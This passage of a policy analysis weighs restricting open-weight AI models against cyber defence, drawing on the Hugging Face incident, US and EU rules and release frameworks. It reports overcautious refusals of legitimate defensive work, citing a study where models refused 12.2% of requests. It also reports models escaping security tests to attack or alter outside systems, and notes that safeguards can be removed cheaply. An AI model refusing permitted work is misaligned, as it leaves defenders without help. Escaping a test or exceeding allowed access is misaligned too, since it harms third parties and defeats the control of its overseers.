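Hugging Face's staff first sent the records to closed models through commercial APIs, but the developers' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own hardware. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this let them finish in hours what would usually take days, and no credentials or attack data left the company. Hugging Face didn't name the closed models, but Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* identifies them as Anthropic's.

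Five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that the attackers were its own models, which had escaped from a security test. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test. The case therefore didn't involve a foreign hacker with downloaded weights.

Opponents of restrictions immediately cited the case. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said the safeguards had "actually impaired defensive security" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business depends on open models, said they had let his staff work without anyone's permission. In its more restrained written account, the company said the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised defenders to have a model ready to run on their own hardware.

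The case shows that safeguards can block a real defender in an emergency, and that an open-weight model some months behind the best closed ones can be good enough for the job. A single case can't establish how often this happens. GLM-5.2's contribution is also uncertain because, as Commey notes, nobody ran the models on the same records under matched conditions.

The obstacle in this case was also the developers' filters, not a law. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, so closed developers can solve this problem for defenders they have already vetted. But a US ban on Chinese models would have taken away the model that Hugging Face used instead.

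*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests that student teams made to AI models while defending live systems in an American competition. The models refused or avoided 12.2% of them. The rate was 34.3% for analysing malware and 43.8% for making systems more secure, but zero for analysing logs. Refusals were more common when students said they had permission (21.8% against 11.6%), perhaps because attackers often make the same claim. The models dated from 2024, and the filters on newer ones can behave differently, as they did when Hugging Face was analysing logs.

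The June order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline is the clearest example of a national rule hurting defenders. Within two days, more than 40 security specialists had signed a letter objecting that the order had taken the best models away from defenders, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and the number of signatories later passed 100. Foreign defenders are especially exposed to such decisions. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns that another government's export order can leave a country without the tools its adversaries have.

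### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Even without restrictions, it is unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more from capable models. The open letter of July 2026 says defenders need models comparable to the attackers', but Amodei thought broad access was at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders.

Saxe makes the best case that AI favours defenders. They outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and can check their software before they release it. Skilled attackers could already break into almost any organisation, so AI may add less to what they can do. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe argued in June that if attackers had been held back by a lack of unknown flaws to exploit, AI would already have caused a visible surge in break-ins. He would support locking down a frontier model if the evidence changed.

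In August, TeamT5 reported that Chinese attacks had doubled. The same month, *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting* (Uren, 2026) described a group that had built seven families of remote-control malware, apparently with AI's help, to spy on Central Asian governments. The security company Bitdefender linked the group to China with medium confidence. Uren considered it the first compelling example of a disciplined espionage group making AI part of its normal work.

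These findings weaken Saxe's claim that AI hasn't made attackers more active. But they are weaker evidence for restricting frontier models, because the hackers TeamT5 described mostly used less capable models that anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that a rise in recorded attacks may partly reflect better detection.

Defenders also have more to protect. Zhang notes that an attacker needs only one way in, and cites early polling in which experts leaned towards attackers gaining more, at least in the short term. CNAS, as summarised in Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, says defenders may be unable to afford the best models for all their systems, while attackers can afford to test a few. If a thorough check costs $1,000 per system, a company with 5,000 systems would spend $5 million checking them all, while an attacker could try 50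 of them for $50,000.

Software makers are in a better position because one fix can protect all their customers, but open-source maintainers have already struggled to keep up with the flaws Anthropic reported. A hospital with old equipment and one IT employee would benefit even later.

### A worked example

A simple calculation shows which of these uncertainties matters most. Suppose a rule prevents the publication of a model stronger than any existing open-weight one. Set the total expected harm from attacks without the rule at 100, and assume that harm falls in proportion to the capability an attacker loses. The net benefit is

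(s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + s₃r₃) − d

where s is each kind of attacker's share of the harm, r is the fraction of their capability that the rule removes, and d is the extra harm that follows because defenders lose the model too. All the figures below are illustrative guesses.

| Attacker | Share of expected harm | Capability removed | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers | 50 | 2% | 1 |
| Criminal groups | 40 | 15% | 6 |
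| Lone attackers | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Total | 100 | | 12 |

If the loss to defenders adds 8 points of harm, the rule prevents 4 points overall. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Changed assumption | Harm avoided | Loss to defenders | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 8 | +4 |
| The rule has no effect on states | 11 | 8 | +3 |
| Criminal groups lose only 2% of their capability, like states | 6.8 | 8 | −1.2 |
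| Defenders lose more | 12 | 13 | −1 |
| States cause 90% of the harm, criminal groups 8% and lone attackers 2% | 4 | 8 | −4 |

The answer depends on whether criminal groups can get an equivalent model as easily as states can, how much defenders lose, and how much of the harm comes from states. The claim that the rule can't stop states barely changes it. A ban on using already published models would do worse than any row in the table if it left attackers' capability intact, because the first term would be zero and defenders would still lose something.

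Commey's more detailed model gives a similar result. It compares four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Permanently closed access was the best policy in 2.5% of cases when misuse by opportunists was lowest and in 38.2% when it was highest. How quickly states found substitutes mattered less. Closed access was best in 25.3% of cases when they were slowest and in 12.9% when they were fastest. These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose, so they aren't probabilities that a policy is right.

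### Why biology may be different

With biological misuse, a larger share of the added danger may come from small groups and individuals than with hacking, because states already employ experts and would struggle to keep a pandemic away from their own people. Defenders would also lose less from restricted access, because a better model can't immediately produce and distribute a vaccine. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers within days, but Amodei expects defence against an engineered virus to take years even in the best case.

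Suppose states account for 20% of the expected biological harm, organised groups for 40% and lone attackers for 40%, and the rule removes the same fractions of capability as before. The rule would avoid 26.4 points of harm. If the loss to defenders is 2 points, the net benefit is 24.4 points, about six times the figure for hacking. The failure to stop states matters even less here, since reducing their capability provides only 0.4 points of the benefit.

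This result assumes that a model would substantially help an attacker. MacCarthy describes a test in which a Chinese open-weight model, with its safeguards removed, answered a researcher's question about how to make poliovirus. The test doesn't show that the answer was correct or that a beginner could have followed it. If laboratory skill is the main obstacle, withholding the model would prevent much less harm than the example suggests.

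## Rules for testing, release and access

A rule on open-weight models has most of its effect before the developer publishes the weights. The US government now reviews the strongest closed models before release, but reportedly exempts open-weight ones. The European Union's AI Act covers both kinds once the computing used to train them passes a threshold. Governments can also accept that strong models will spread, and repair software before they do. This helps regardless of what foreign developers do, but repairs have so far been too slow to finish in time.

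### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before the Commerce Department took Anthropic's models offline. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a voluntary review. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before offering it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together.

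The section on the review also states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence for developing or publishing models. Some people had wanted a mandatory review, but David Sacks secured the voluntary terms and the 30-day limit, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

The administration finished the details in early August and kept them private. Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that the threshold is classified. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that by mid-October outsiders still didn't know which models the review covered.

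*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said it leaves out open-weight models. If the reason is that these models are weaker, the exemption will become harder to justify, because by August Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had nearly matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability prompted the order.

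Government testers can still examine open-weight models, as CAISI did with Kimi K3, but the order sets no consequences for what they find. CAISI also has testing agreements with developers, who often supply versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed.

The order doesn't specify what happens to a company that declines a review. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the June action against Anthropic showed what happens, and that OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 launch with that example in mind. The think tank, which opposes the administration, also describes a hypothetical in which officials secretly grant early access to one political party and deny it to the other. It has no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders can't check while the list of partners is secret.

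Secrecy also favours large companies. Only a handful attended the briefing on the framework, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). A company that knows the criteria can plan a release around them, while a smaller competitor has to guess. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) makes the same argument and adds that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. The exemption for open weights partly offsets this advantage by sparing their developers the review.

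### What Congress could add

In September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules based on a model's capabilities, with independent assessment and tests that a model must pass before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). It also backed the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would require outside safety reviews (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants the federal government to have a role in testing (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*).

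Mandatory reviews would give the public clearer rules than an unpublished framework, but their cost could concentrate AI development among large developers. A $2 million review would add 0.2% to the budget of a developer that spent $1 billion on a model and 20% to that of one that spent $10 million. Requiring reviews only for models above a capability threshold would exempt most small developers, and public funding for tests could help the few whose models cross it.

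A Senate draft bill would let the government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Those state laws might include California's SB 53, which requires developers of the largest models to publish how they manage risk.

A separate bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Such an order could work well for a hosted model, but not for downloaded copies.

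For now, the White House relies on voluntary commitments from AI companies. On 29 September, six of them signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

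### The EU's rules for open models

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information about the model to companies that build on it, have a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of their training data. The Act waives the first two duties for a developer that publishes the weights and information about the model's design under a free licence that lets anyone use, change and pass on the model.

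That waiver does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold as posing systemic risk. Developers of these models must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The security duty makes little difference when anyone can download the weights, but the testing duty matters as much for an open model as for a closed one.

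Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, so it would reach the threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens:

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹³

Moonshot trained the earlier Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. If it trained K3 on even slightly more, K3 is above the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, where heavier duties apply. A training run of that size costs about $35 million at $5 per chip-hour, so the companies that face these duties can afford to test their models. The rule therefore does little to concentrate the industry.

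The amount of computation used to train a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is, because developers keep getting more ability from the same amount. The NSA's benchmark measures hacking ability directly, which makes it a better basis for a rule about hacking. But the American threshold is secret, while a developer can work out the computation figure used in the EU's rule before training starts.

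The Act covers modified models less well. Tse and colleagues point out that someone who significantly changes a model's capabilities or risks can become its legal provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, the rule of thumb is that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Removing refusals takes minutes and tens of dollars, so a person who does it and uploads the result would fall far below that threshold.

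Foreign developers must obey the EU AI Act if they offer a model in the EU. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order a model off the European market. Moonshot might comply to keep its European customers, but a developer with no business in Europe could ignore the fine.

### Testing open and closed models alike

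MacCarthy wants the American review to cover every sufficiently capable model, whether or not its developer plans to publish the weights. He gives the example of Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1, which gained internet access during a security test through a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this in August, weeks after offering the model to customers. MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt a later version from the same checks just because Meta intends to give it away.

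Developers can test an open model without its safeguards, as OpenAI did with GPT OSS. This answers the usual objection that testing open models is pointless because attackers will remove their safeguards. MacCarthy gives a weaker answer, that people can also strip safeguards from closed models through fine-tuning or distillation.

MacCarthy would ban a model that fails testing and also make compliance a condition of access to the American market. This would give Moonshot and Z.ai a reason to cooperate, because they sell hosted access as well as publishing weights. But if they refused, people could still download the model from ModelScope, a Chinese site.

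| Rule or proposal | Whom it binds | Capability threshold | When it applies | Who decides | If a foreign developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of June 2026 | Developers that agree; open weights reportedly exempt | Classified hacking benchmark | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get access | NSA director | Nothing in the order itself |
| EU AI Act | Anyone who offers a model in the EU | 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Before and after release | The developer tests; the Commission enforces | Fines and removal from the EU market |
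| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | 10²⁶ operations | Disclosure by the time of release | The developer | State penalties, if California can collect them |
| MacCarthy's proposal | Open and closed developers, foreign and domestic | Highly capable models | Before release and afterwards | The US government | Loss of the American market |
| Tse and colleagues' guidelines | Developers that adopt them | Models near the frontier | Throughout development | The developer | Nothing |

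Testing open and closed models equally would reduce misuse most if it kept dangerous models from ever becoming public in any country. Otherwise, it would mainly make them harder for casual attackers to find. Strict tests would also tend to concentrate the strongest models in closed companies, even if the same rules applied to open ones. A closed developer whose model failed could add filters and try again, while an open developer would have to retrain the model or withhold the weights.

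### Describing the attacker first

Two frameworks from 2026 give developers a way to decide about a particular release. Suppose, for example, that a developer has finished an open-weight model, M, that hacks about as well as the best American models tested in July. With its refusals removed, M completes six of ten simulated attacks on a company network and builds working attacks for about half the known browser flaws it tries.

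Before any testing, the developer uses Zhang's taxonomy to write down which attackers it is worried about, much as medical researchers register a plan before a trial. This stops it from picking a convenient attacker after seeing the results. The table lists Zhang's six attributes with illustrative guesses for M.

| Attribute | Lone attacker | Ransomware gang | State contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
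| Technical sophistication | Runs other people's tools | Adapts tools | Fine-tunes models |
| Prior domain knowledge | Little | Company networks | The particular target |
| Organisational capacity | One person | Ten people | Fifty people and a government client |
| Operational infrastructure | A cloud account | A rented server | Its own servers |
| Financial capacity | $1,000 | $90,000 | $1 million |
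| Time horizon | Weeks | Three months | A year |

These profiles change how much testing is enough. At $46 per attempt, AISI's price for GLM-5.2, the lone attacker can afford 21 attempts and the gang about 1,950. Suppose M breaks into a well-defended network once in 100 attempts. The chance of at least one success in n separate attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ

That is 19% for the lone attacker and almost 100% for the gang. A developer that ran ten tests would see no successes about 90% of the time and might conclude that M couldn't do it. To be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%, the developer would need about 300 failures in a row, which would cost roughly $14,000. The calculation fits a gang that tries many companies better than one that keeps attacking a single network, where defenders would notice.

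Even thorough tests can't prove a model harmless. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor, who told Canadian legislators that tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". In February 2026 Anthropic said it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could still monitor and restrict Opus 4.6 after release, but M's developer would be unable to do this with M.

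### From test results to a release decision

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Tse and colleagues, covers the whole decision in six stages. Applied to M, they would go roughly as follows:

1. **Identify the risks.** The main one is that people remove M's refusals and share the result. M could also cause accidents if a company weakened its safeguards through careless fine-tuning.
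2. **Set a threshold.** The developer considers where people will run M, who might misuse it, what it can do after modification, and how well society can cope. M crosses the threshold if the first three together outweigh the fourth.
3. **Analyse the model.** The developer trains a copy for hacking, gives outside auditors full access, and compares M with existing models. It repeats the relevant tests if it later changes M's training or tools.
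4. **Evaluate the risk.** Green means full release, yellow means restricted or staged release, and red means suspension.
5. **Reduce the risk.** Measures that last, such as filtering the training data, have to come before or during training. Because M is finished, the developer can mostly choose only how to release it and what to publish alongside it.
6. **Assign responsibility.** The developer, download sites and cloud hosts each need someone to handle incidents.

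M probably belongs in the yellow zone. Publishing it adds less risk than it would have in July, because GLM-5.3 can already build complete attacks. But M may be more reliable than GLM-5.3, and defenders are slow to fix flaws. The developer would release M in stages, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, and publish the weights last. If tests showed M crossing one of the framework's red lines for cyberattacks, the developer would have to suspend the release.

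Another developer could reasonably choose a different zone, because the framework doesn't say how to combine the four considerations in stage 2. The framework leaves the decision to the company that wants to release the model, and one such company, Z.ai, helped write it. It also recommends lighter checks for models well below the best closed ones. That could become dangerous as the frontier advances, because in a year M may be far behind the best closed models but still able to break into a hospital that hasn't improved its defenses.

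The guidelines don't set a length for a staged release. Security researchers often give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and a law could set a similar minimum delay for releasing weights. A delay would reduce misuse only if nobody published an equally good model in the meantime. It would concentrate power less than a permanent ban, since everyone would eventually get the model. Until then, the partners chosen for early access would have an advantage over other companies, so publishing the criteria for choosing them would matter.

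### Using the delay to prepare

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner of CSET proposed relying less on restrictions. Once one company has built a model with a dangerous ability, the cost of matching it falls, and she expects containing that ability to become steadily harder and more intrusive. She calls the time between the first such model and widespread access an "adaptation buffer", which society can use to prepare. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a call to action on cybersecurity that takes a similar approach.

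Trump's June order creates a clearinghouse where government and industry can coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. It also tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. But it provides no new money, and only asks the budget office whether existing grants could pay for AI tools that find flaws.

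The figures from Anthropic's Glasswing programme give a rough idea of how much a buffer can achieve. By May 2026 the maintainers of open-source software had fixed 14% of the serious flaws reported to them in the programme's first weeks. If they fixed 14% of the remaining flaws every month, the share fixed after t months would be

1 − 0.86ᵗ

They would have fixed 45% of the reported flaws after four months and 65% after seven, the range AISI estimates for the lag in hacking. Reaching 90% would take 15 months. The true rate may be higher because many of the reports were recent, but AI models keep finding new flaws.

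Money can speed up the repair of software flaws. If checking and repairing a flaw takes a programmer two days at $800 a day, then 10,000 flaws cost $16 million. That is much less than the cost of one large training run, but the programmers must know the software, and there may not be enough of them. Hospitals with machines too old to update would need new equipment, which costs far more.

The buffer also exists only if a closed developer reaches a new capability first. If Moonshot published the first model with some new hacking ability, defenders and attackers would have it on the same day. Defenders also need to know which abilities to prepare for, and most of them can't learn this from a classified benchmark. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that has proposed ways to strengthen the June order, argues in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that people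 shouldn't have to accept high-stakes AI outputs on faith in institutions alone. Publishing a warning such as "models can now attack this kind of equipment" would help a water company without telling attackers how to do it.

Adaptation reduces the harm from every kind of attacker, including state agencies that no access rule reaches. It also concentrates power less than the other options, because it doesn't limit who may build or publish a model. But it depends on a few companies giving defenders early access, so a small business could remain exposed for most of the buffer while a large bank prepares.

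### What the United States and China would have to agree on

A rule on publishing weights would work only if the United States and China both enforced it. MacCarthy thinks cooperation is feasible if it is narrow and technical. He notes that the two governments already work together against online scam centres and child abuse networks, and that AI safety talks were due to begin in September 2026. China may have the legal means to enforce such a deal, because its draft export catalogue could require a licence to publish some weights.

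Shared tests would be the first difficulty, because a good test of hacking ability contains real attack methods, which neither government wants to show the other. The two governments could instead choose a published model, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, as a reference and each run it on their own secret tasks. Each would then report only how much better or worse a new model did than the reference.

The reference could also provide a common threshold. On CAISI's scale, a model 200 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro would solve about 76% of the tasks that K3.1 Pro solves half the time. The countries could agree that any such model must go through joint review before publication. They would have to keep the same reference for years, because replacing it with each new release would keep raising the permitted level of danger. They would also need a way to settle cases in which their secret tasks produced different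 results.

Checking compliance would be unusually easy for published weights. A tester can record a hash of the file, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single weight, and anyone could later use it to confirm that the developer had published the model it submitted. Other countries could also download the model and repeat the tests. A developer that skipped the review would soon be found out, but the weights could not be taken back. The agreement would therefore need penalties severe enough to deter the first violation, such as loss of market access or chips.

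Secret models are much harder to check. The servers needed to finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days would draw more than 36 megawatts, and inspectors might find a site that large from its power supply or chip purchases. But a hundred servers, enough to train a model like Kimi K2 or run thousands of hacking agents, would draw only about one megawatt and could fit in an ordinary data centre. Neither government is likely to let the other inspect its intelligence agencies' computers.

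An agreement could keep the most dangerous weights away from criminals and smaller states for some time, while Chinese and American agencies kept their own models. It would also give two governments a say over what everyone else may download. France or the United Arab Emirates might accept that if they helped set the threshold and their security teams got early access. Otherwise, they would have good reason to support developers outside the agreement.
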